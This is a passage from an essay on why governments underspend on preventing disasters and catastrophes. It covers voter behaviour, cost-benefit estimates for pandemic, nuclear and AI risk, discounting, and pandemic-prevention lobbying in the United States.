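The best reply is to limit what the proxy can do. Under the Welsh rule, the commissioner makes an argument and the public body must either act on it or publish its reasons for refusing. A biased proxy can then waste officials' time but cannot impose a policy, and elected politicians remain responsible for the decision. The drawback is that a government can still ignore the future if it publishes its reasons. That seems acceptable for most subjects, because a stronger proxy could do serious damage if it were wrong.

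Better information about what future people will think could also make the proxy less arbitrary. Baumann discusses a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano to survey people regularly about policies from 10, 20 or 30 years earlier, and to let traders bet on future results. For example, a market could show whether traders expect people in 2045 to say that governments did too little about climate change between 2015 and 2025. A proxy who claimed otherwise would have to explain why the market was wrong.

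Baumann notes that propaganda could distort those later judgements. A regime that crushed its opponents might also leave behind only people who approved of it. Catastrophic risk adds a further problem, because nobody could collect on a bet that a policy would cause human extinction. Prices would therefore reflect only the futures in which people survived, and a reckless policy could look like a success because the survivors would remember its benefits.

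## Whether living voters reward prevention

Giving everyone affected by a disaster a vote would protect them only if they used it to reward politicians for prevention. They might not, even when their own lives and homes are at stake. A town pays for a levee this year, but the flood may come ten years later, under a different mayor. If the levee holds, residents see only a week of heavy rain and may not realize that the levee prevented a disaster.

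Politicians who do nothing can lose office if disaster strikes. But in the model from *To Act or not to Act?* (2020), voters may also punish incumbents for precautions that later look unnecessary and wasteful. In 1976, for example, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and critics still cite the campaign as an overreaction. The vaccine prevented little, but voters would have seen just as little illness if it had stopped a pandemic.

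### Disaster spending and votes

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra tested whether American voters reward prevention. They combined records of disaster damage, federal spending and votes in the country's roughly 3,100 counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They classed spending as relief if it came after a disaster, such as compensation for lost crops, and as preparedness if it came before, such as flood control and emergency planning. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and national swings between elections, so the results depend on changes in spending within a county.

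Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points, equivalent nationally to one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative, and even the top of its 95% confidence interval was less than a sixth of the estimate for relief.

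Voters' failure to reward preparedness matters because preparedness seems to have been a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on it over two election cycles cut damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. The extra 1% cost $6.7 million and prevented $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Assuming a 4% interest rate and that projects lose 6% of their value each year, they put the total benefit of a dollar at about $15.

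Politicians and researchers often repeat the $15 figure, but it is imprecise. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the first cycle alone. The $15 figure is also an average over past projects, and the next project may be worth less if governments tend to fund the most urgent ones first. Still, preparedness would have been worth its cost at the low end of the range.

Presidents seemed to favor disaster relief, which voters rewarded, over preparedness. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra calculated that spending another $1 per person on preparedness, about $291 million in 2000, would have brought a net benefit of around $4 billion if it worked as well as earlier spending.

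### Why preparedness earned no votes

There is little evidence that impatience explains why voters fail to reward prevention. If voters remembered only recent events, spending in the year before an election should have had a larger effect than spending over three years, and it did not. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term earned no votes either, so the problem was not simply that a later president got the credit.

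Who received the money mattered more. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to people or businesses, not when it paid for public work such as clearing debris, as the theories of public spending would predict. Healy and Malhotra could not properly test whether voters would also reward preparedness money paid to individuals, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending took that form.

Later research supports the finding on relief. *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) reviews several studies in which voters rewarded incumbents for relief money, prompt disaster declarations and visible leadership. In one of them, Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller (2011) estimated that the German government's response to the 2002 Elbe flood raised the ruling party's vote by about seven percentage points in affected areas. About a quarter of that gain lasted until the next election,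 three years later.

Disasters can also create demand for prevention, though perhaps not for long. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood defences. The measure won 67% in Los Angeles County, which most of the spending would not directly protect. In New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there called flood protection the top concern. Healy and Malhotra attribute this drop to fading attention, but the two surveys asked different questions, and some repairs had been done by then.

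### What voters say they want

Healy and Malhotra concluded from how people voted that voters "seem interested only in the cure", but the same votes could come from people who want prevention and fail to notice when they get it. Preparedness spending in their data came to less than $2 per person over three years, and much of it went on training, planning and other work that few residents would see.

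Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% said they wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

The survey then described governors running for re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, while others had refused. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Prevention spending raised the share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

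The pandemic may have inflated these results somewhat. By 2023, support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, twice as much as support for spending more on relief. But respondents still put prevention first, for natural disasters as well as disease. In an earlier survey by Bechtel and Mannino, the typical respondent gave preparedness $48 million of a hypothetical $100 million disaster budget.

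Survey respondents can favour prevention without paying for it, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 referendums on disaster prevention that state legislatures put on general election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all referendums that legislatures put on the ballot over a similar period. The sample is small, and legislatures may have waited for a recent disaster before holding these votes. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that voters do not want to pay for prevention.

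The two studies are compatible if voters want prevention but seldom learn who provided it. Gilens's respondents read what each governor had done, whereas real voters have to find out for themselves. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite research finding that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that voters want more money for both preparedness and relief, while legislators remain more willing to fund relief.

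### Why an honest politician may do too little

Better publicity would not help if voters distrusted the politician spending the money. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) model voters who are fully rational and know they are getting too little prevention, but cannot observe politicians' motives. The following example, which is simpler than their model and uses invented numbers, shows how such distrust can hold back even an honest politician.

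Suppose a mayor can build one of two levees. The small one costs $2 million and prevents $5 million of flood damage, a net gain of $3 million. The large one costs $10 million and prevents $15 million, a net gain of $5 million. Four in five mayors are honest. One in five would build the small levee properly, because the contract offers too little to steal, but would give the large contract to a friend who builds something useless, costing the town $10 million.

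After the election, the winner serves one final term and faces the same choice about another stretch of river. An honest mayor will then build the large levee and a corrupt one will steal the money, because neither needs to win another election. A newcomer is therefore worth $2 million to the town on average (80% of $5 million, minus 20% of $10 million).

Voters can see the size of the first contract, but they cannot tell whether the levee is sound until a flood tests it. A corrupt mayor has more to gain from a large contract than an honest mayor does, so a large contract makes voters suspicious. If they think there is more than a 20% chance that the mayor is corrupt, they are better off electing a newcomer. A small contract gives them no reason to replace the mayor.

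| What an honest mayor does | Town's gain this term | Town's expected gain next term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the small levee and wins re-election | $3 million | $5 million | $8 million |
| Builds the large levee and loses | $5 million | $2 million | $7 million |
| Builds the large levee and wins, because voters can check the work | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |

An honest mayor who cares only about the town will build the small levee, because losing the election might put a thief in office. A corrupt mayor will also build the small levee, then steal in the final term. Voters re-elect every mayor, although they know each has built too little. Gailmard and Patty likewise conclude that incumbents underspend on prevention, and that voters re-elect them at very high rates and would punish them for spending more.

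The voters' suspicion in this example is reasonable. If they trusted every large contract, honest mayors would build the right levee in both terms, but corrupt mayors would steal twice. The town would gain $4 million on average, compared with $5 million when voters are suspicious. It would do better if voters could check the work, for instance through an independent inspector.

The model is hard to test with election results, because politicians who expect voters to punish them for spending more will not do it. *Climate Games* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2024) tested the underlying suspicion in an experiment. Four players together had to contribute enough money to build a levee, or an imaginary flood would wipe out their real earnings. Only a fifth player, the leader, knew what the levee cost. In some groups, the leader could keep a quarter of anything the others contributed beyond the true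 cost, and so had a reason to exaggerate it.

When the leader named the highest possible cost, 32% of players believed it if the leader had nothing to gain, but only 20% did if the leader could profit. The share contributing enough to meet that cost was 61% in the first case and 51% in the second. Distrust therefore reduced prevention, but about half the players still paid in full despite having good reason to suspect a lie.

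Gilens's survey also suggests that distrust is only part of the problem, since respondents did not find the risk of corruption or waste an especially good reason to prefer relief to prevention. Where distrust does matter, governments can commit the money to a specific plan in advance. Talbot Andrews recommends this in UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*, which also describes an Oklahoma mayor who obtained prevention funds with few details about their use and, by Andrews's account, in effect embezzled $4 million.

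### When people vote on the policy itself

A referendum avoids part of the trust problem, because voters choose a policy without having to judge a politician's motives. An experiment in *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) suggests that direct votes can also protect later generations. Groups of five played an "intergenerational goods game" online for real money. Each group shared a pool of 100 units, from which each player could take up to 20. If the players took 50 units or less between them, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, every later group got nothing.

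When players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool because a minority took far more than their share. If four players take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, their total of 60 destroys the pool.

In another version, players voted on how much each of them should take, and everyone received the median amount. If three players vote for 10 units and two vote for 20, each receives 10 and the group takes 50. Under this rule, groups consistently preserved the pool. Voting also reassured players who were willing to hold back only if others did. Voting failed to preserve the pool when the result bound only some players.

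The experiment is good evidence that free riding can destroy something most people want to preserve, and that a binding vote can prevent this. Unlike the levee's beneficiaries, the players who held back gained nothing from doing so. But the vote could protect the pool only if a majority were willing to make that sacrifice. If three of the five players had voted for 20 units, the group would have emptied the pool.

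Real decisions about catastrophic risk are also much harder than those in the game. The players knew exactly how much they could safely take and what would happen if they took more. Nobody could dispute the threshold, and no official could waste the units players left behind. The sacrifice was small, and the vote bound everyone who could do damage. A country that votes to restrict a dangerous technology cannot bind developers abroad, so its situation is more like the version of the game in which voting failed.

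### When democracies invest for the long term

Elected governments sometimes impose costs now for benefits much later. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs used the history of pensions in Britain, Germany, Canada and the United States to study how they do it. In the late 1990s, for example, Canada's federal and provincial governments agreed to raise contributions to the national pension plan from about 6% of covered earnings to 9.9% by 2003. They invested the extra money for future retirees.

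Jacobs argues that three conditions make long-term policy investments possible. Politicians must feel electorally safe enough to impose the cost, expect the policy to bring larger benefits to society in the long run, and be able to overcome organised groups that would rather keep the money or make somebody else pay.

A small safety programme easily meets the first condition, because few voters will notice a cost of a few cents each. Politicians therefore risk little by supporting one, but they also have little reason to spend time on it, since voters don't reward prevention. The second condition is harder to meet. A pension fund's managers can report its balance every year, but nobody can measure how many catastrophes a testing office has prevented. Pensions also have future recipients who already pay in and expect their money back.

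MacKenzie (2013), in *Future Publics*, argues more broadly against what he calls the "democratic myopia thesis", the claim that democracies are short-sighted by nature. He accepts that elections can encourage short-term thinking, but says democracies can also change what people want. Citizens who have to justify their views to one another may find it harder to defend a policy that benefits them at the expense of later generations. MacKenzie therefore wants institutions outside elections that encourage such discussion, and thinks short-term positions could become a political liability under the right conditions.

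Jacobs has the stronger evidence, because the governments he studied imposed the costs. MacKenzie's argument is political theory and mainly shows what democracies could do. The Yahaba trial, in which residents imagined living in 2060, gives MacKenzie some support, but those residents did not have to win an election afterwards.

### Patience, information or trust

For disasters that voters may live to see, lack of information seems to be the largest problem. Voters supported prevention when a survey or ballot paper described the choice, but gave presidents no credit for programmes they had probably never heard of. Limited evidence from a programme called Project Impact suggests that publicity can help. In the late 1990s the US emergency agency FEMA gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each for prevention and involved local businesses and leaders. The Democrats, who held the presidency,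 did 1.9 points better in those places between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra could not rule out other differences between the communities.

The second explanation is distrust, which can look like impatience. In a US survey experiment, Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews (2012) found that people were less willing to support a policy whose benefits would come later, largely because they doubted the benefits would ever arrive. Distrust probably matters most for large, expensive projects whose quality voters cannot judge, and less for programmes too small for them to notice.

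It will be harder to inform voters about efforts to prevent technological catastrophes than about flood prevention. People near a river can remember the last flood and see how high the new levee is. Nobody has lived through a catastrophe caused by an engineered virus or an AI system, and an office that tests these technologies may have to keep its most important findings secret. If it publishes nothing, neither voters nor a legislator who wants to defend its budget can tell whether it is doing useful work.

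Voters' impatience could still be a serious problem when the benefits arrive after everyone who paid has died. The studies of floods and storms cannot show whether it is, because most people who pay for a levee expect it to protect them. The players in Hauser's experiment did protect strangers who came after them, but they gave up only a little money.

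## What prevention is worth to people alive today

A catastrophe in the next ten years would mostly kill people who are already alive. If safety spending would benefit them enough to justify its full cost, then the fact that future generations have no say cannot be the only reason too little is spent. Economists can check whether the benefit is large enough with cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's cost with what people would pay for its effects. For safety spending, they need to estimate what people would pay to lower their chance of dying.

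### Pricing a lower chance of death

Governments price reductions in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life, the sum they assign to avoiding one expected death. Suppose 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to their risk of dying that year. Together they receive an extra $10 million, and on average one of them dies from the added risk, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US agencies rely mainly on wage comparisons like this one, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The figure measures what people pay for small changes in risk, not what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

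The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012 (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021). The federal consumer safety regulator used to value a child's life at twice the adult figure, but it withdrew that guidance in February 2026 (Federal Register notice, 2026).

### A $400 billion programme

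In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply this method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, but count only American lives.

Their risk estimates come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord. Over the next century, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of at least one, which is about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. At least five people in nine would die in such a catastrophe, so the average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying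 in a car crash.

Shulman and Thornley propose a programme that would cost about $320 billion over a decade, which they round up to $400 billion. Most of it would pay for pandemic defences, including vaccines, protective equipment and a national network to look for new pathogens in rivers and wastewater. Nuclear risk and AI would get up to $10 billion each. They assume the programme would cut the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points.

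| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people a catastrophe would kill | 5 billion ÷ 9 billion | 5/9 |
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.1 percentage points × 5/9 | about 0.055 percentage points |
| Expected American lives saved | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value of those lives | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, if the benefit comes in ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
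| Part that goes to Americans alive in 2025 | 80% of $646 billion | $517 billion |

The remaining 20% goes mostly to children born during the decade, so the calculation excludes later generations. The programme would cost about $1,200 per US resident and benefit Americans already alive by about $1,570 each, so a selfish voter who believed the figures would support it.

Several of the assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. The $7 million value was the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and 7% was the highest discount rate the White House told agencies to use. Discounting reduces the value of a benefit for each year people wait for it. Shulman and Thornley also assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets no benefit until the end. With their preferred estimate of a 0.5-point cut in risk, the department's main 2021 value of $11.8 million and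 a 3% discount rate, the benefits come to $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

They also leave out people outside the United States. A 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of losing 5 billion people saves 5 million lives in expectation, and fewer than 4% of those are American.

### A much larger answer for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) reasons that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than annual US output per person (about $85,000). He compares this with COVID-19, when Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

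In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which arrives after about ten years. They should keep spending on safety until another dollar brings no more benefit than a dollar of consumption. This gives the condition

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, and δ is the remaining risk. V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by one year's consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend nearly 2% of their income on safety.

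The full model gives much larger numbers because Jones assumes that spending reduces the risk much more effectively. In his main case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one year's entire GDP would remove a quarter of it.

| Assumption | Best annual spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9% |
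| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| Future people, as many as are alive today, also count | 29.5% |

Still ignoring future generations, Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

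In 33% of the simulations, however, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was so small or so hard to reduce that even the first dollar bought less than a dollar's worth of safety. If the risk in the main case were 0.1% instead of 1%, for example, the first dollar would bring only about 30 cents of benefit. But a government cannot know which simulation is closest to the truth, and under Jones's assumptions the first dollar returns well over a dollar on average. It therefore has reason to spend less than the favourable cases suggest, but still to spend something.

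Both calculations imply that living people would gain from more safety spending, but they support very different amounts for AI. Shulman and Thornley's programme includes at most $1 billion a year for AI, while Jones's figure of 1% of GDP is over 300 times that. Shulman and Thornley priced a list of things a government could buy. Jones calculated how much would be worth spending if there were enough useful projects to fund at that scale, which nobody has shown to be the case.

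### How large the risk is

To be worth $400 billion to Americans already alive, the programme has to cut the chance of catastrophe by about 0.077 percentage points, or 1 in 1,300. If the risk is 17% a century, that means removing about 4% of the decade's risk. At 5% a century, it means removing 15%, and at 1%, it means removing 77%, which no plausible programme would do.

Forecasters disagree by about that much. In a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks, the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of prediction) put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median specialist put it at 6%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, their estimates were 9% and 20%. An event that kills 5 billion people falls between that threshold and extinction. The tournament is weak evidence about AI today because AI has advanced a great deal since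 2022.

The higher estimates have problems too. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity. But in an earlier survey, small differences in how the questions were worded changed researchers' answers implausibly.

The case for preventing pandemics can rest on one that has already happened. Economists have estimated that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1% chance of happening each year, cutting that chance by a fifth is worth about $32 billion a year. The programme's pandemic measures would cost about $30 billion a year. The benefit is only slightly larger than the cost, and the one-fifth cut is a guess, but the estimate doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. It also leaves out the value of any protection against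 worse pandemics.

### How much risk the money would remove

Nobody has measured how much safety spending reduces the chance of a global catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a very large number of worlds consistent with what we know, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That seems plausible for a decade of work on vaccines, laboratories, nuclear weapons and AI, but the estimate is a judgement, and their conclusion depends on it.

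Ord's sharper objection, made in comments on a draft, was that a programme can pass the test as a whole even if much of it is poor value. Suppose the best $200 billion of spending brings $500 billion of the benefit and the other $200 billion brings $146 billion. The whole programme passes, with $646 billion in benefits for $400 billion, but the second half costs more than it brings, so the government should fund only the first. Thornley accepted that a fuller analysis would have to deal with this, but replied that each part might well pass under less pessimistic assumptions.

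The objection is stronger because the measures overlap. In Shulman and Thornley's example, an engineered virus has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and monitoring wastewater would halve the second. Either measure alone cuts the overall risk by half a percentage point. Once one is in place, the other cuts it by only a quarter of a point.

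### Small-risk prices and large risks

The value of a statistical life is a rate for small changes in risk. A worker who wants $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would not necessarily pay the same rate, $5 million, to escape a 50% risk, because few people have that much. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, explains that in the standard model people pay less per unit of risk as the reduction gets larger.

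This problem hardly affects Shulman and Thornley's result, because their programme cuts each person's risk by about 5.5 in 10,000, not far from the changes researchers use to estimate the value. It is more serious for the $100,000 in Jones's opening calculation, which values avoiding a 1 in 100 risk, 100 times larger than 1 in 10,000. His full model partly corrects for this, because each extra dollar people give up matters more to them as their consumption falls.

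The standard value may also be too low for catastrophes. Hammitt notes that people plausibly pay more to avoid risks that they dread or that are catastrophic and uncertain. Colmer (2020), in *What is the meaning of (statistical) life*, likewise argues that estimates probably understated the benefits of COVID-19 measures. Nobody knows how far these effects offset the limits on what people can pay.

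Health economists often use a stricter test, which values each year of healthy life. At $100,000 a year, Shulman and Thornley's programme is worth $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At $50,000, the programme as a whole would fail the test, though its best parts might still pass. US researchers have often cited that lower threshold, but it dates from the 1990s.

### What discounting does to distant people

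A benefit ten years away keeps about half its value even at a 7% discount rate. Over a century, the choice of rate matters far more. The table gives the value today of a $1 trillion benefit at three rates.

| When the benefit arrives | 2% | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | $820 billion | $744 billion | $508 billion |
| In 100 years | $138 billion | $52 billion | $1.2 billion |
| In 200 years | $19 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.3 million |

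In guidance issued in 2003, the White House told agencies to assess regulations using discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The Biden administration replaced these in 2023 with 2%, which OMB's *Circular A-4 Appendix* (2023) derives from 30 years of inflation-adjusted returns on government debt. The rate declined for more distant effects, gradually reaching 1.1% for those between 2164 and 2172, the National Law Review reported. President Trump restored the 2003 guidance in early 2025, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

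Federal spending programmes have separate guidance. OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored the 1992 version, which has a standard discount rate of 7%. At that rate, an official would value a $1 trillion benefit in 2126 at little more than $1 billion today.

The best argument for discounting is that money has other uses. A dollar that earns 3% a year grows to $19 in a century, and could then buy more safety than it can today. But the argument holds only if somebody invests the money and leaves it alone for 100 years, which governments rarely do, and if no catastrophe destroys the fund.

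Impatience is a weaker reason to discount future deaths. A 30-year-old may care less about their own life at 80, but a government that discounts deaths in 2150 out of impatience is discounting other people's lives. Later generations will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them, but richer people also pay more to reduce their risk of dying. At a 7% discount rate, if the value of a statistical life rises by 1.5% a year, saving one person today would count as much as saving about 200 people in 2126, instead of nearly 870 if that value stayed constant.

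Discounting also shrinks the apparent loss from extinction. About 3.6 million people are born in the United States each year. If births continued at that pace forever, and if preventing a birth were as bad as a death, which many philosophers deny, all future Americans would count as 120 million people at a 3% discount rate and 51 million at 7%, compared with about 330 million alive now. An official who applied these rates would therefore base most of the case for prevention on people alive today.

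### Refuges

Some safety measures do little for living people. Shulman and Thornley discuss refuges, which are well-stocked shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. Suppose one costs $1 billion and holds 1,000 people. If each of them would otherwise have a 1% chance of dying in a catastrophe over the decade, the refuge saves about 10 lives in expectation. Valued at $7 million each, those lives are worth $70 million, far less than the refuge costs. But if everyone else died, later generations might exist only because of the people inside.

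A government could still fund refuges if enough people wanted it to for unselfish reasons. Shulman and Thornley would include citizens' "altruistic willingness to pay" in the analysis, meaning the amount citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. If US residents were willing to pay an average of $5 each a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year. The Justice Department has already counted this kind of value. In analysing a rule on access to public buildings, it noted that the benefits would justify the costs even if people who do not use wheelchairs were willing to pay an average of only pennies each.

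According to Shulman and Thornley, many people who care about refuges don't simply donate because they will pay only if others do too, and a tax can guarantee that others pay. Governments pay for other public goods for the same reason.

The $5 is an illustration, since nobody has measured what Americans would pay for refuges. One survey suggests only that opinions about extinction can shift. About 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity. The share rose to 50% when researchers asked respondents to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when researchers told them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. However, people who agree that extinction is uniquely bad might be less willing to pay taxes to prevent it.

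### Whether to argue from future people

Shulman and Thornley want advocates to ask governments only for measures that pass a cost-benefit test that counts what citizens would pay out of altruism. They worry about basing policy on longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority. A government that considered the loss of all future generations overwhelmingly bad might have to cut pensions and medical care to remove a minuscule risk of extinction. Voters would not accept those cuts, and might come to distrust anyone who spoke for future generations.

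Ord agrees that the interests of living people justify substantial spending, but doubts they justify as much as Shulman and Thornley suggest. Britain, for example, has about a fifth of the US population, and he thinks its government values a statistical life at about a fifth of the US figure. On the same assumptions, the $646 billion benefit would shrink to about $26 billion for Britain, which could not justify funding the programme alone. Thornley replied that several countries could share the cost. Ord answered that such agreements are hard to reach.

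Ord also thinks that advocates should sometimes appeal openly to future generations. He argues that cost-benefit analysis may persuade a civil servant but bores many voters and politicians, and that some of the most admired leaders, including those who helped end slavery, did more than follow public opinion. Thornley accepts that advocates may make the moral case to voters, but he objects to governments imposing large costs that citizens are unwilling to bear. He also argues that officials cannot use appeals to the future to work out how much a billion dollars of spending must reduce risk to be worthwhile.

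Ord has suggested raising the world's spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, and perhaps eventually to 1% of global output. These proposals are not extreme. Most of Charles Jones's simulations support spending at least 1% of US output on reducing the risk from AI alone, even without counting future generations.

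## Who lobbies for spending on pandemics, asteroids and nuclear risk

Someone has to ask Congress to fund prevention, however much it is worth to people alive today. Three older risks have long enough records to show who does. Companies that sell vaccines to the government lobby for pandemic preparedness. Some scientists, a few laboratories and a society of space enthusiasts lobby for asteroid detection. Some of the country's largest contractors lobby for nuclear weapons, but few groups lobby for work that makes nuclear war less likely.

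### The pandemic money in Build Back Better

COVID-19 had killed more than 600,000 Americans when Congress considered how much to spend on preventing the next pandemic. In 2021 the White House proposed $30 billion as part of Build Back Better, a package of social and climate spending. Within months, Democrats in Congress were considering as little as $5 billion, according to The Hill's *Democrats consider scaling back new funds to fight next pandemic*. In September the White House announced a $65 billion plan for the next seven to ten years and compared it to the Apollo moon missions, but asked for only $15 billion to start it.

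The bill that moved through the House that autumn contained about $10 billion. According to The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*, $7 billion of this would have gone to general public health work, such as hiring staff and replacing old computer systems at health departments. Only $3 billion was for laboratories, vaccines and treatments. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop medicines for emergencies, could have received $1.3 billion of that.

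Hardly anyone argued against preparing for pandemics. Pandemic funding lost out to other programmes as the package shrank from $3.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, largely because Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator whose vote the party needed, objected to the cost. Lee Harris wrote in *The American Prospect* at the time that AARP, which lobbies for retired people, would protest if Democrats dropped new health benefits, but pandemic prevention had no similar group behind it. Ritchie Torres, a New York congressman who organised a letter from 20 Democrats asking for the full $30 billion, also blamed a lack of organised advocacy.

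Some groups did ask Congress for pandemic money. Big Cities Health Coalition's *BCHC and Partners Urge Congress to Support $16 billion in Pandemic Preparedness* is a joint letter signed by biotechnology companies and their trade associations, public health bodies and a group called COVID Survivors for Change. Many of the signatories could expect to receive some of the money. But Manchin rejected the whole spending package in December 2021, and the Inflation Reduction Act, which replaced it in 2022, left out the pandemic money.

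In March 2022 President Biden tried again with a larger request, for $88.2 billion over five years in mandatory funding, which would not need a new appropriation each year (White House, *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense*, 2022). Bloomberg Law's *Biden Seeks Funding for Future Pandemics as Covid Aid Stalls* (2022) notes that Congress was already refusing to approve $22 billion for the pandemic still under way. Congress passed neither request.

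Congress later cancelled about $27 billion of unspent pandemic funds in a 2023 deal to raise the federal debt limit, over the objections of public health groups (Bloomberg Government, *Lobbying Grows Against Debt Deal's Covid Clawback Ahead of Vote*). A spending package in March 2024 recovered another $4.3 billion, but gave BARDA an extra $65 million and the national stockpile of emergency medicines an extra $15 million (Axios, 2024). The worst pandemic in a century had led to trillions of dollars of relief but very little new money for prevention, much as Healy and Malhotra's work on floods and storms would suggest.

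### A lobby with one main patron

Guarding Against Pandemics ran the most ambitious campaign for such spending. Gabe Bankman-Fried, a former congressional aide, founded the group in July 2020, and his brother Sam, the billionaire founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for most of it. The group's 2021 appeal for donations, *Guarding Against Pandemics*, argued that nobody had yet lobbied systematically on catastrophic pandemics.

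Diamond's 2022 *Washington Post* investigation, *Before FTX collapse, founder poured millions into pandemic prevention*, found that the group had spent more than $1 million on lobbying in about a year and hired at least 26 lobbyists, including a former senior aide to Manchin. The brothers and their network spent at least $70 million on pandemic prevention from October 2021, including research grants and campaign donations. More than $11 million went to supporting Carrick Flynn, a biosecurity researcher who ran for Congress in Oregon and won less than 19% of the primary vote.

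A single patron could pay for lobbyists but could not fund direct gifts to candidates alone. US law lets one person give at most $5,000 a year to a political action committee that makes such gifts, so the group still had to recruit many small donors and again faced the collective action problem Olson described.

Sam Bankman-Fried told Harris that he wanted pandemic preparedness to become a routine budget item before the parties could fight over it. This is a sensible way to avoid making enemies but, as Harris observed, a programme without popular support is easy to cut when Congress has to shrink a bill. The group may have helped to keep $10 billion in the House bill when some Democrats wanted $5 billion, but its influence is hard to separate from the White House's.

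Guarding Against Pandemics had more success with rules and organisation than with funding. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Guarding Against Pandemics* lists the PREVENT Pandemics Act among the bills the group lobbied on. Congress adopted much of that bill in December 2022, including a new White House office for pandemic policy, but did not provide the tens of billions of dollars that Biden had requested.

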